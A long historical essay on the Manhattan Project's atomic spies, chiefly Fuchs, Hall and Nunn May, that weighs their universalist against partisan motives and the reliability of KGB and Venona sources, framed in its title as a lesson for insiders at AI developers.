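# Atomic spies who acted for universalist ideals, and what they suggest about insiders at AI developers

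## The bomb project and the people who spied on it

The atomic spies gave the Soviet Union secret information about the atomic bomb that the United States, Britain and Canada built during the Second World War. Historians have identified about a dozen of them, including physicists, engineers, a machinist and a secretary. Most held ordinary jobs on the project or close to it. A few, above all the physicists Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and Alan Nunn May, explained their actions in terms larger than party or country, speaking of humanity or of the danger of one nation being the only one with the bomb.

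### The project and its sites

The Manhattan Project took its name from its first offices, in New York. The US Army ran it from 1942, under General Leslie Groves, and spent about $2 billion on it, a little under 1 percent of what the country spent on the whole war. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that the workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944. Far more people worked on the project in total because turnover was high, with a fifth of the workers on the Hanford building site leaving every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, and the report records around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946.

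Nearly all of these people built or ran factories. A bomb needs material whose atoms will split in a chain reaction, and the project produced two such materials. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from natural uranium, of which it makes up less than 1 percent. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium out of ordinary uranium. Los Alamos, a laboratory in the New Mexico desert, designed and assembled the bombs. It had a couple of thousand staff at most, a number barely visible on the personnel report's graph.

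Britain had begun its own bomb research, code-named Tube Alloys, before the American effort began. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two countries and Canada agreed to work as partners. Some British scientists went to New York and Los Alamos, and others joined a British-Canadian team that worked on reactors in Montreal and later at Chalk River, Ontario. They were few, but American scientists were almost unanimous that the bomb would have come materially later without them, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report that the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled after the first wave of arrests. After the war, Britain built its own bomb. Its main research laboratory was Harwell, near Oxford, where Fuchs became head of theoretical physics.

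Groves split the work so that each person learned only what the job required, which this report calls need-to-know division. Many workers never knew they were helping to make a bomb. The committee's staff estimated that, of roughly 200,000 people in the three countries, only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union "sweeping data of vital significance".

### Why the implosion design was worth stealing

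A chain reaction keeps going only if there is enough material in one place, an amount called the critical mass. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, escape through the surface. The simplest bomb, the kind dropped on Hiroshima, therefore keeps two pieces of uranium-235 apart and then fires one into the other down a gun barrel.

The gun design does not work with plutonium made in a reactor. This plutonium contains an isotope whose atoms split spontaneously, so the chain reaction starts while the pieces are still coming together, and the heat blows them apart before much of the material has reacted. Los Alamos confirmed this in 1944 and had to find a faster method. It turned to implosion, in which high explosive around a ball of plutonium is set off at many points at once and squeezes the ball from every side.

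Squeezing works because the critical mass depends on density. In denser metal a neutron travels a shorter distance before it hits an atom, so the radius of the smallest ball that can sustain the reaction shrinks in inverse proportion to the density. Mass is density times volume, and volume is proportional to the cube of the radius. The critical mass therefore falls with the square of the density, so at twice the density a quarter of the plutonium is enough.

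The hard part is squeezing the plutonium evenly. An explosion spreads outward from its starting point, and a ball pushed harder on one side squirts out of the other. Los Alamos solved this with "lenses", shaped blocks of fast and slow explosive that bend the separate blasts into a single shock wave closing in on the centre. Working out their shape took some of the best physicists and mathematicians alive, but the finished design could fit in an envelope. It also suited the Soviet Union, which was short of good uranium ore. For a country in that position, plutonium was the quicker route to a bomb, provided that someone knew how to set it off. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a replica of the plutonium weapon that the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023).

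Stealing the lens design properly took training. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made moulds for the lenses, passed on sketches of them, but he could not supply a formula concerning the lenses when a Soviet official in New York asked for it. The Joint Committee's staff thought that Fuchs could have supplied it and probably did. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) warns that the fame of the Los Alamos spies has inflated the laboratory's role at the expense of places like Oak Ridge. Most of the work of making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium.

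### From ally to adversary

Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies from June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, until May 1945. The United States joined them in December 1941. Roosevelt and Churchill nevertheless kept the bomb project from Stalin. President Truman finally told him of a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, and Stalin replied that he was glad to hear of it and hoped the Americans would use it. Soviet intelligence had been reading about the project for years, but James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had missed the point.

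With Germany beaten, little held the allies together. Stalin imposed communist governments across eastern Europe, the victors disagreed over how to run Germany, and United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy failed. By 1947 the United States had made it policy to contain Soviet power. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, and the Korean War began in 1950.

Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May all began spying while the Soviet Union was an ally, so they could say that they were only helping an allied government, a defence that Fortune calls misguided. Fuchs, however, continued until 1949, after the alliance had ended. Because treason in English law meant helping an enemy, and the Soviet Union had been an ally, prosecutors instead charged Fuchs under the Official Secrets Act, which carried a maximum sentence of fourteen years.

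### Three physicists before their first contact

Klaus Fuchs, the son of a German Lutheran pastor, joined the Social Democrats as a student. The party expelled him in 1932 for backing the Communist candidate for president, and he became a Communist. Nazis once beat him up and threw him into a river. After Hitler took power, he hid for five months and then got to England. He earned a doctorate in physics at Bristol and then worked in Edinburgh. In 1940 the British government interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada. In May 1941, within months of Fuchs's return, the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him to join the bomb research at Birmingham. Once Fuchs understood what the work was for, he contacted the Soviets through a fellow German Communist in London. The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, which summarizes the file kept by MI5, the British security service, dates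 his offer to 1942, but some accounts put the first meeting in 1941.

Theodore Hall, a New York furrier's son, entered college at fourteen and left Harvard with a physics degree at eighteen. He was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he measured the critical mass of uranium and then ran experiments on implosion. In October 1944, on leave in New York for his nineteenth birthday, he looked for someone who could reach the Soviet government. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he first tried the Communist Party's office, while other accounts say he first tried Amtorg, the Soviet trading company. He found Sergey Kurnakov, a writer on military affairs for a Soviet paper, and handed him a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the bomb.

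Alan Nunn May was an English physicist, trained at Cambridge, who had been a devoted but secret communist before the war. He joined the British project in 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943, where he became a senior member of the nuclear physics group and visited the project's laboratory in Chicago three times. Unlike Fuchs and Hall, he did not seek out the Soviets. According to the Joint Committee, officers at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa already knew of his politics and his work when they approached him, and shortly before the war ended he gave one of them samples of uranium.

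### The known spies

In the table, a volunteer is a spy who made the first approach. KGB here means the Soviet state security service, which had other names in those years, and the GRU was Soviet military intelligence. Venona was the American programme, later joined by Britain, that decrypted part of the wartime Soviet intelligence cables.

| Spy | Job and access | Volunteer or recruited | Stated or likely motive | How and when exposed | Penalty |
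|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist: uranium separation in New York, implosion at Los Alamos, later Harwell | Volunteer | Communist conviction | Venona lead in 1949; confessed in January 1950 | 14 years; served nine |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos: implosion experiments | Volunteer | Said he feared an American monopoly; disputed how far this was hindsight | Venona, 1950; public in 1995 | None; never charged |
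| Alan Nunn May | Physicist in Montreal: reactors, some knowledge of Hanford | Recruited by the GRU | Said he acted for the safety of mankind; also a communist | A Soviet cipher clerk's defection in Canada, 1945 | 10 years; served over six |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos: lens moulds | Recruited through his wife and brother-in-law | Family and communism; some money | His courier named him, 1950 | 15 years; served nearly ten |
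| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Recruited, with his brothers | Communism (likely); what he passed is disputed | FBI informant, 1954–55; public in 2019 | None; left the US in 1951 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety specialist at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Trained GRU agent | Service to the Soviet Union (likely) | FBI inquiry from 1954; public in 2007 | None; left the US in 1948 |
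| Engelbert Broda | Austrian chemist at Cambridge: British reactor research | Recruited through a fellow Austrian communist | Communism (likely) | Notes from KGB files, published in 2009 | None; died in 1983 |
| Melita Norwood | Secretary at a London metals research association that worked for Tube Alloys | Recruited in the 1930s | Said she wanted to protect the Soviet social system; value of her material disputed | A KGB archivist's notes, public in 1999 | None |
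| Russell McNutt | Engineer in New York: designs for the Oak Ridge plant | Recruited by Julius Rosenberg | Communism (likely) | FBI inquiry in 1950 found no proof; public in 2009 | None |

The most important spies for a study of conscience are Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May. They were scientists who understood what they were giving away, and each has some claim, strong or weak, to a universalist ideal, meaning a commitment to the good of humanity as a whole that its holder puts above duties to a state or employer. But all three were drawn to communism before they saw any secrets. Partisan loyalty, meaning allegiance to one party, movement or state even when its followers justify it as good for everyone, was therefore present from the start and cannot be cleanly separated from their universalist motives.

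George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, became a Soviet citizen, and returned to the United States in 1940 as a GRU agent. The GRU was his employer all along, so he did not betray an employer in the way Fuchs did. His work stayed so secret that, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, Vladimir Putin may have learned of him only in 2006, from a portrait in a GRU museum.

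Relatives and friends recruited others. Greenglass learned what he was working on from his wife, who had heard it from the people who wanted to recruit him. Julius Rosenberg, the husband of Greenglass's sister Ethel, ran the ring. Rosenberg also recruited his friend Russell McNutt, who worked in Manhattan for Kellex, a main contractor for the Oak Ridge plants. The KGB pressed McNutt to take a permanent post at Oak Ridge. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he declined partly because he did not want his family living there and partly because he feared for his investment in a holiday resort. History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies* reports that before historians matched the cover names in the cables to McNutt, some investigators had guessed that they referred to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

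Oscar Seborer's case is the least settled. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files on an informant inside the American Communist Party. A lawyer close to the family had told the informant that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 KGB message describes what seems to be the same family group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the GRU may have had the material earlier, and they point to a Soviet medal that Seborer received in 1964. The medal makes it likely that he gave something of value, but it does not show what he gave.

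Norwood and Broda never worked at the American sites. Norwood was a secretary at a metals research body, and Broda was a refugee scientist on the British side of the project, in Cambridge. They are relevant because Soviet intelligence used sources across the alliance, but we can learn less from them about what happens inside a closed laboratory.

### How many of the staff spied

The common estimate that spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's staff is safe as an upper limit. Seven of the known spies worked on the American side: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer, Koval, McNutt, and Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist whom Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe as identified years before the famous cases became public. Seven people is about one in 18,000 of the peak workforce of 125,310, and about one in 69,000 of Wellerstein's 485,000.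 The project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists (2014) summarised on its release, counts about 100 suspected espionage cases. Even if each case had involved one real spy, spies would have made up 0.08 percent of the peak workforce.

Both numbers in the fraction are uncertain, however. Wellerstein's total rests on an assumed rate of turnover and may count people twice if they left and came back. The number of spies is even less certain. Aftergood (2014) found in a stray page of the same history that officials in 1944 believed they had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies. In 1951 the Joint Committee listed three people who had definitely passed secrets while employed on the project. It added Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but conceded that he might have given nothing away before he left. *Betrayal, treason, lies,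 and spies* (Gibson, 2025) gives the Los Alamos laboratory's own count for its wartime site as four, and the fourth name became public only in 2019. The number has also been overstated. For years some writers believed in another Los Alamos spy, "Perseus", whom Klehr and Haynes judge to have been a Russian invention to shield Hall.

The rate of spying also varied within the project, which the average doesn't show. Four spies among a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos is about one in 500. If Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May all belonged to the few hundred people with the most important knowledge, and a few hundred means 300 to 500, then between 0.6 and 1 percent of that group spied. These numbers are too small to show that physicists were less loyal than carpenters. The Joint Committee's staff also rejected that conclusion, arguing that Soviet intelligence sought out the people who understood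 the secrets and ignored nearly everyone else. But the rate in the smaller group matters more to anyone guarding a secret, and Fuchs alone could supply both the method of separating uranium and the design of the bomb.

Most of the people who had that knowledge kept it secret, including many who held left-wing views or dreaded an American monopoly of the bomb. What do these cases show about skilled insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's secrets, who put a cause above their institution? And how much of that applies to technical staff at companies building artificial intelligence?

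## What the spies said about their reasons

Fuchs, Nunn May and Hall each explained himself more than once, to listeners who wanted different things from him. Fuchs dictated a confession to a British interrogator in January 1950, talked to the FBI in prison a few months later, and met KGB officers after his release. Nunn May gave a few sentences of explanation in 1946 and a few more when he left prison. Hall told his reasons to a Soviet contact, who wrote them down, in October 1944, on the day he handed over his first report. He said nothing in public until 1997.

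The weight a spy's explanation deserves depends on what he stood to gain from it. He had reason to sound high-minded when facing a judge and loyal to the Soviet Union when trying to win over a Soviet contact. If he gave both the same reason, he probably believed it. Even so, he may have come to prefer that reason only later, and nobody can testify reliably about what he would have done in a situation that never arose.

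That limit is a problem because universalist ideals and partisan loyalty differ mainly in such situations. Nearly every communist of the 1940s believed that the party's victory would be good for everyone, so a spy's use of a word like "mankind" does little to show which motive he had. When the interests of the favoured state and humanity conflict, a universalist deserts the state, while a partisan stays with it or decides that there is no conflict. How each man reacted when Soviet policy shocked him is therefore evidence of his motive, as is whether he wanted some second country to have the bomb or the Soviet Union in particular.

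### Fuchs's confession

Fuchs at first denied that he had spied, but on 27 January 1950 he dictated a confession to William Skardon of MI5 at the War Office in London. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces the closing passage, with Skardon's note that Fuchs read the text through, altered it where he wished and initialled every page. The wording is therefore probably close to his own. MI5's investigation had produced no evidence of espionage and, according to The National Archives, the conviction rested solely on what he said.

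The public heard only part of Fuchs's confession. Stars and Stripes reported in *Fuchs Confession Tells of Split Mind, Full Confidence in Soviet Policy* (1950) that the prosecutor, in court on 10 February, skipped the opening pages on Fuchs's early life and began with his release from internment. Fuchs had explained in those pages how he came to think as he did.

Fuchs began his account with his father, a pastor who followed his conscience even when it defied convention and told his children to go their own way even when he disagreed. His reason for joining the Communist Party was less lofty. *Klaus Fuchs*, a page on the history website Spartacus Educational, quotes him as saying, "I felt I had to be in some organization." The party told him to finish his studies because a communist Germany would need people with technical training, and he did. He also described learning to put party discipline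 above personal decency and to treat qualms about fair dealing as a weakness in a political fight. He was still as ready to defy authority as his father had been, but he now let the party decide what was right.

In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, the state that had driven Fuchs into hiding. He said the pact gave him his first doubts about Soviet foreign policy. He found it difficult to understand, but eventually accepted that the Soviet Union had signed it to gain time. He responded as a partisan would, about two years before he had any atomic secrets to give away.

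Klaus Fuchs said little about the decision to spy. When he learned what the work in Birmingham was for, he "decided to inform Russia". In the extract that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed, he explained that he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union "fight each other to death". These are reasons for helping the Soviet Union, and nothing in the passages that the prosecutor read out concerns the danger of an American monopoly. That concern would have been odd in 1941 or 1942, when nobody had a bomb and the scientists' main fear was that Germany would get one first.

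In the most famous passage, Fuchs described how he lived among the colleagues he was deceiving. He said he had used his Marxist philosophy to keep his thoughts in two compartments. In one he was "the man I wanted to be", easy and happy with other people. He could relax there without fear of giving himself away, because he knew the other compartment "would step in if I reached the danger point". At the time he thought he had made himself free, "completely independent of the surrounding forces of society". Looking back in 1950, he called it "controlled schizophrenia", using the word in its popular sense of a split mind.

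His colleagues' memories fit this account of his outward behavior. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that everybody liked Fuchs and that he visited other scientists' homes about twice a week. When people discussed the international exchange of scientific information, Fuchs was neither prominent in urging it nor reluctant about it. "If he was a spy, he played his role absolutely perfectly," Bethe told a newspaper. However, Bethe could not know what Fuchs had been thinking, and the story of the divided mind suited Fuchs in 1950 because it let him say that the friendships had been real. The story also explains how he kept spying but not why he started, since a man spying for money could have divided his mind in the same way.

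Fuchs said his spying grew over time. At first he had meant only to tell the Soviet government that the project existed, but his contacts wanted more details and he agreed to supply them. He concentrated on the results of his own work, but at Los Alamos he also passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb, the implosion design. He called this "the worst I have done". He seems to have felt that he had some right to give away his own calculations, but not a design that belonged to a whole laboratory.

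Soviet sources partly support Fuchs's account. In March 1944 his American courier, Harry Gold, asked him for a general description of the uranium separation plant. According to Gold's report, quoted by Spartacus Educational, Fuchs disliked the request because he had already described the process in England, and because it would be dangerous for him if anyone found such notes, since his work in New York did not cover the subject. He agreed anyway. So the requests did grow, but on this occasion Fuchs objected to the repetition and the risk, and raised no moral objection. The modest beginning was also short. Soviet files date his recruitment to August 1941 and his first delivery of material to September. Elsewhere in the confession, Fuchs said he had "no hesitation in giving all the information I had", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was carefully limiting what he gave.

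After the war Klaus Fuchs came to disapprove of many Soviet actions, though he still believed the Soviet Union would build a new world and that he would take part in it. At Harwell he began to sift what he handed over, a process that "went up and down with my inner struggles". He made his last delivery in February or March 1949. He missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next.

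He gave a peculiar reason for stopping. He said it had become clear to him that Soviet influence would not spread over all of Europe for a long time, and he had to decide whether he could go on handing over information without being sure he was doing right. His doubt was about carrying on for years in uncertainty, and he might have lived with that uncertainty if a Soviet victory had looked close. The end of the American monopoly cannot have been his reason, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, months after his last delivery.

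Fuchs ended his confession by talking about people he knew. His father had told him that he might move to the Soviet zone of Germany. Fuchs could not bring himself to stop him, so he reported the plan to the authorities. He supposed that he had lacked the courage to settle the matter himself and had left it to others. He worried about the blow to Harwell and about the suspicion that would fall on his friends. He said he had realised that there are standards of moral behaviour "that are in you" and that a person cannot disregard. In the last lines he praised the "deep rooted firmness" that enabled many of the English people he had met at Harwell to live decently, and admitted that he had no idea where it came from. He did not mention humanity at large in this part of the confession. His attachment to the laboratory and a few friends had weakened his attachment to the Soviet Union.

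### What Fuchs told other listeners

Two FBI agents interviewed Fuchs in prison between 20 May and 2 June 1950, after a court had given him the maximum sentence. The government was also preparing to take away his British citizenship, and the head of MI5 asked for a two-week delay so that the Americans could question Fuchs before the proceedings antagonised him. Fuchs said beforehand that he would not answer purely personal questions about his friends. According to an FBI summary of the case, he told the agents that all his spying came from his belief in communism, and from the same desire that had led him to work for the party in Germany. Soviet conduct had troubled him at times, but he had always managed to reconcile himself to it until he broke off in 1949.

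Soviet officers had described Fuchs in much the same way while he was still spying. *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* (2007), based on notes that the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev made in the 1990s, includes a message that Moscow sent to New York in January 1944. It describes Fuchs as working "on an ideological basis", without regular pay, though he would not turn down a gift of money. But when he was offered $1,000 in February 1945, he refused it, saying the Soviets needed it more than he did. He accepted £100 after the war, too little to explain years of risking prison. After the arrest, Fuchs's father told a reporter by telephone that if his son had done it, it was "only because of his idealism and regard for communism".

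Fuchs's account of his doubts was much less stable. He moved to East Germany on his release in 1959. Time's *East Germany* relayed a report that he had begun to doubt communism in prison, but the University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)* describes him as a committed communist after his release, and the East German party honoured him. He had told Skardon that there were moral standards he could not disregard, but he later told KGB officers that bourgeois influence was to blame. Each explanation suited its audience, so neither is good evidence of what changed his mind in the late 1940s.

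Fuchs said he started spying because he was a communist who wanted to help the Soviet Union. This explanation is better evidence because he gave it to both the British and the Americans, and it agrees with the Soviet files. He hoped for a better world for everyone, but he expected the Soviet Union to build it, and until the late 1940s he settled every doubt in its favour. Of the three men, he is the clearest case of partisan loyalty.

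### Nunn May's statement

Nunn May said much less about his reasons. In a brief 1946 confession quoted by The Independent, he said that "the whole affair was extremely painful to me" and that he had taken part only because he saw it as "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind." He pleaded guilty but refused to identify his associates or give details of what he had done.

Taken alone, this is the most universalist statement by any of the three. Nunn May mentioned neither communism nor the Soviet Union in it, but he also didn't explain how giving a Soviet officer uranium would make mankind safer. He may have meant that an American monopoly was dangerous. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found traces of other justifications, "especially in May's case": that an ally deserved all possible help, that scientists had always exchanged ideas freely, and that atomic data might help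 a comparatively backward country develop its industry. The appeal to free exchange is universalist, unlike the appeal to helping an ally, but none of these reasons has much to do with safety.

The committee's staff also thought him a liar. He had admitted writing the Soviets a report on atomic energy as he knew it, but claimed that most of the information was of a kind about to be published anyway. The staff replied that he knew far more than anyone had published even by 1951, so one of the two statements had to be false. This goes a little too far, since he could have left things out of his report. Still, a defendant who plays down what he gave away may also make his motives sound better than they were. The staff took his refusal to name his Soviet contact as a sign that he had not repented. That is plausible, but people also refuse to inform on others for non-political reasons.

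Nunn May had worked on the project since 1942, and he started spying when officers from the Soviet embassy approached him. His statement explains why he agreed. If he had long believed that secrecy endangered mankind, he could have looked for a Soviet contact himself, as Hall did.

Greed is the only motive we can more or less rule out. The Soviets made Nunn May take $500, which the committee's staff describe as a standard technique for binding a source. In September 1947 the Association of Scientific Workers asked the British government to reduce his sentence and, as the Otago Daily Times' *Plea for Leniency* (1947) reported, rejected any suggestion that he had acted for gain. When he left prison, his sister-in-law handed reporters a typed statement, which Time's *Great Britain* quotes: "I myself think that I acted rightly." He added that he believed many others thought so too. He probably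 meant it, since he no longer had a sentence to reduce and expressing regret would have made his return to ordinary life easier. But loyalty to a party could have convinced him that he was right as easily as concern for mankind. His words are universalist, but his secret communism and his readiness to help when Soviet officers asked suggest party loyalty, and he said too little for anyone to decide between the two motives.

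### Hall in 1944 and in the 1990s

On 23 October 1944, Hall met Sergey Kurnakov in New York after a roundabout search for someone who could reach the Soviet government, and Kurnakov wrote a report of their conversation the same day. Hall spoke in English, Kurnakov wrote partly from memory, Vassiliev took notes from the KGB's copy half a century later, and a translator turned Vassiliev's Russian back into English. No argument should therefore depend on the exact wording, but the general meaning of what Hall said is clear enough.

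Kurnakov asked Hall why he thought he should reveal American secrets for the sake of the Soviet Union. Hall replied that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". But he said that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union ought to know about it and follow the progress of the experiments, so that it would not have to submit to blackmail at the peace conference. He also said that the fate of his generation depended on the Soviet Union.

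If Hall meant this literally, he would have preferred that only the Soviet Union have the bomb, and he settled for sharing because that was impossible. This differs from the monopoly argument, the claim that it was so dangerous for only one country to have the bomb that giving it to a second made the world safer. Someone who accepts that claim should worry nearly as much about a Soviet monopoly as about an American one.

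Hall, who had just turned nineteen and was biting his nails, had a reason to praise the Soviet Union. Kurnakov suspected a trap, and praise was the obvious way to convince him. But Kurnakov also noticed things that do not fit a party loyalist. Hall had cooled towards the Young Communist League while still at his first college, because he could not stand its leaders' narrow-mindedness, and Kurnakov could not make out his present politics. Hall even worried that once communism had given everyone a good life, people would sink into "spiritual atrophy" for lack of anything to fight for. Kurnakov wanted his superiors to take Hall seriously, so he had no obvious reason to invent Hall's doubts. However, Hall also told him that he had come to terms with the 1939 pact, as Fuchs had.

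Hall next explained himself in two written statements to Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel for their 1997 book *Bombshell*. He wrote that in 1944 he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons if there should be a postwar depression". He was probably thinking of the 1930s, when the slump helped bring Hitler to power. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* noted that he did not admit to any specific act of espionage. He had good reason not to, since the FBI had pointed out in 1950, in the case of Fuchs's courier, that wartime espionage carried the death penalty and that prosecutors could therefore bring charges at any time.

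The two accounts overlap more than Hall's critics might expect. Hall's fear that the Soviet Union would face blackmail at the peace conference was already a fear of what a monopoly would let its owner do, so he did not invent the idea fifty years later. There is also a faint trace of the economic worry. Kurnakov suspected that the American party's new line on economic questions had troubled Hall, though Hall did not say so.

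By the 1990s Hall had lost his trust in the Soviet Union and no longer called it the one country fit to hold the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History summarises his position in 1997 as a belief that countries should share atomic information. According to Kirkus Reviews, he admitted in *Bombshell* that he had been naive about Stalin's Soviet Union. He also said in later life that he had acted out of compassion, to save the Soviet people from a nuclear attack. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) finds it ironic that this makes the young communist an early believer in deterrence, closer to Henry Kissinger than to Oppenheimer. But wanting to protect the Soviet people is not quite the same as wanting to protect the world. According to an article in The Nation that is sympathetic to Hall, he and his friend Saville Sax were worried that the Soviet Union would be excluded from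 some new weapon before Hall knew what he had been hired to build. If that is right, his concern for the Soviet Union came before his argument about an American monopoly.

Hall said in the 1990s that he had at first meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but Kurnakov's report describes him offering much more. Hall brought a neatly written report with a list of the leading physicists, and he explained how one piece of the bomb would be fired into another as if from a cannon. He told Kurnakov that Germany and the Soviet Union were already working on such a weapon, so the existence of an American project was hardly his main news. By Kurnakov's account, he thought that "the most important thing is not the principle itself, which everyone knows", but how far the practical experiments had got. He offered to meet again to report on them, and said he could also find out about the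 bomb's structure if necessary, though it was outside his division.

When Hall first met a Soviet contact in October, he offered to keep reporting. He may have had a more modest plan earlier in the year, but no record from those months can confirm or exclude that. Fuchs told Skardon nearly the same story, that he meant only to mention the project and then found himself supplying details. The two men were not working together, so their accounts may describe a real pattern in which each disclosure makes the next one easier, but it is also more comfortable to remember a decision that way.

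Hall is the hardest of the three to classify. In 1944 he preferred one state to all others, which is partisan, but he was not taking instructions from a party and he criticised the one he knew. He later lost his faith in the Soviet Union but still did not disown what he had done, because someone who fears a monopoly does not need to think well of the second country to have the bomb. Fuchs's reasons, by contrast, depended on his confidence in the Soviet Union, and he stopped spying as he lost that confidence. Hall could fairly be called a partisan in 1944 who also had a universalist argument available, and who relied on it more heavily once he no longer believed the partisan one.

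### Did anyone in 1944 see a conflict?

Someone who remembered the war might object that this sorting imposes a later distinction on those years. The Soviet Union was an ally, its army was doing most of the fighting against Germany, and many people on the left thought that whatever helped the Soviet Union helped mankind. A young physicist with those views might not have distinguished between serving the Soviet Union and serving mankind.

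Vassiliev's notes contain some support for this. According to a December 1944 report from the KGB's New York station, David Greenglass told his wife when she visited him in New Mexico that the left-leaning workers at Los Alamos were displeased with the camp's leaders for openly trying to keep information from the Soviets. He also said he knew people who thought it necessary to keep "the main ally" informed. This account is second-hand and came through people who were trying to recruit him, but there is a similar story from 1942. Clarence Hiskey, the project chemist, blurted out to a friend that he was working on a bomb that could destroy a whole city. The friend, who was secretly working for the KGB, said he hoped the Soviets knew about it. Hiskey said he hoped so too, then swore him to silence.

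The objection is largely right about how things felt to the spies, and we need not think that Nunn May was lying when he spoke of mankind. But the two motives were still distinct, because they came into conflict both before and after the wartime alliance. The 1939 pact contradicted the belief that the Soviet cause and the defeat of fascism were the same thing, yet Fuchs and Hall both found a way to accept it. After 1945 Fuchs disapproved of some Soviet actions but kept passing information for more than three years, though he held some back. Hall's conduct after the war is more ambiguous. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he went on passing information from Chicago about work on the hydrogen bomb. The wartime alliance could no longer excuse this, but the United States now had a monopoly on the bomb, so either motive would have led him to do it.

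If sympathy for the Soviet Union was as widespread on the project as Greenglass reported, the reasons the spies gave cannot fully explain why they spied, because many of their colleagues had the same reasons. Only four people at wartime Los Alamos are known to have spied out of that sympathy.

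## What Soviet intelligence files record about recruitment

Many people on the Manhattan Project sympathized with the Soviet Union but few spied for it, so it matters how those few came to meet a Soviet officer. Their handlers reported nearly every step to Moscow. Part of that correspondence is now public, mostly through the notes of one former KGB officer.

### The notebooks and their reliability

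Alexander Vassiliev resigned from the KGB in 1990 and became a journalist. Russia's foreign intelligence service then let him read old files for a book on Soviet spying in America. The Wilson Center, the Washington research institute that put his notes online, says he could not photocopy the files but could copy as much as he liked by hand. He saw some personal files and the first volume of the file on the atomic project, which runs to the end of 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, his notes fill 1,115 pages, and the archive remains closed, so nobody outside can compare them with the originals.

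*Alexander Vassiliev*, a page on a website that defends Alger Hiss, a former American official convicted of perjury in a spy case, calls Vassiliev's notebooks important but somewhat unreliable. Vassiliev had no training as a researcher, often copied only what caught his eye, and in many cases took down an extract or a summary. The English translation contains mistakes. The historian Svetlana Chervonnaya found that one of his notes had distorted a 1942 document and that later historians had repeated the error. Vassiliev also lost a libel case in London in 2003 against a defender of Hiss, but the jury found only that the man's remarks were fair comment, not that the notes were false. The website has a cause to defend, but its point about selection is valid regardless. The Russian service also chose which files to show him. Knight (2000), a historian of the Soviet secret police, advises caution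 with all books that came out of such arrangements, because KGB officials had begun to sponsor them to get their own story told in the West.

Venona offers an independent check on Vassiliev's notebooks, since the American codebreakers worked from the wartime cables and had no access to Moscow's files. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) finds nearly two hundred code names that both sources match to the same real name. Some passages in the notebooks are the complete text of cables that the codebreakers had read only in part. This overlap makes wholesale forgery very unlikely. But Venona covers only cables, so it can't be used to authenticate every document, such as Kurnakov's long report on Hall, which went to Moscow in a letter.

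Even an accurately copied report can be unreliable, because these officers' careers depended on the people they recruited. When the KGB's New York station first told Moscow about Hall, a nineteen-year-old junior physicist, it described him as head of the group at Los Alamos. Officers also gave more favorable assessments to superiors than to subordinates. In August 1945 Pavel Fitin, the chief of foreign intelligence, told his minister that agents at the most important atomic sites were supplying extremely valuable information. The same month, Moscow told the New York station that it was doing poorly at finding new agents and had not sent a single new lead all year. The most believable passages are therefore the ones that embarrassed the officers who wrote them, and there are many.

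### Hall looks for a Soviet official

The New York station was not ready for volunteers. In the summer of 1944 somebody brought a top secret atomic document to the Soviet consulate, and the officers there let the person leave without identifying them. They reported this to Moscow in a few lines in a list of enclosures. Moscow replied on 28 August, calling their indifference shocking. A review dated 5 November criticized New York for having recruited only one agent, with limited access, since the atomic work began, and noted that most of the information was coming from England. Hall had already volunteered by then, but the news had not reached Moscow.

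Hall came to New York on leave that October hoping to discuss his work with an official Soviet representative, but he knew none. In some accounts he went first to the trading company Amtorg, but according to Kurnakov's report in Vassiliev's notes, he avoided both Amtorg and the consulate. He went instead to an office that distributed Soviet films and told its director, a man named Napoli, that he wanted to talk about an important military issue. Napoli refused to discuss it but suggested that Hall try a war correspondent, and showed him the title page of the Russian-language newspaper Kurnakov wrote for. Hall studied the address for about thirty seconds and handed the paper back.

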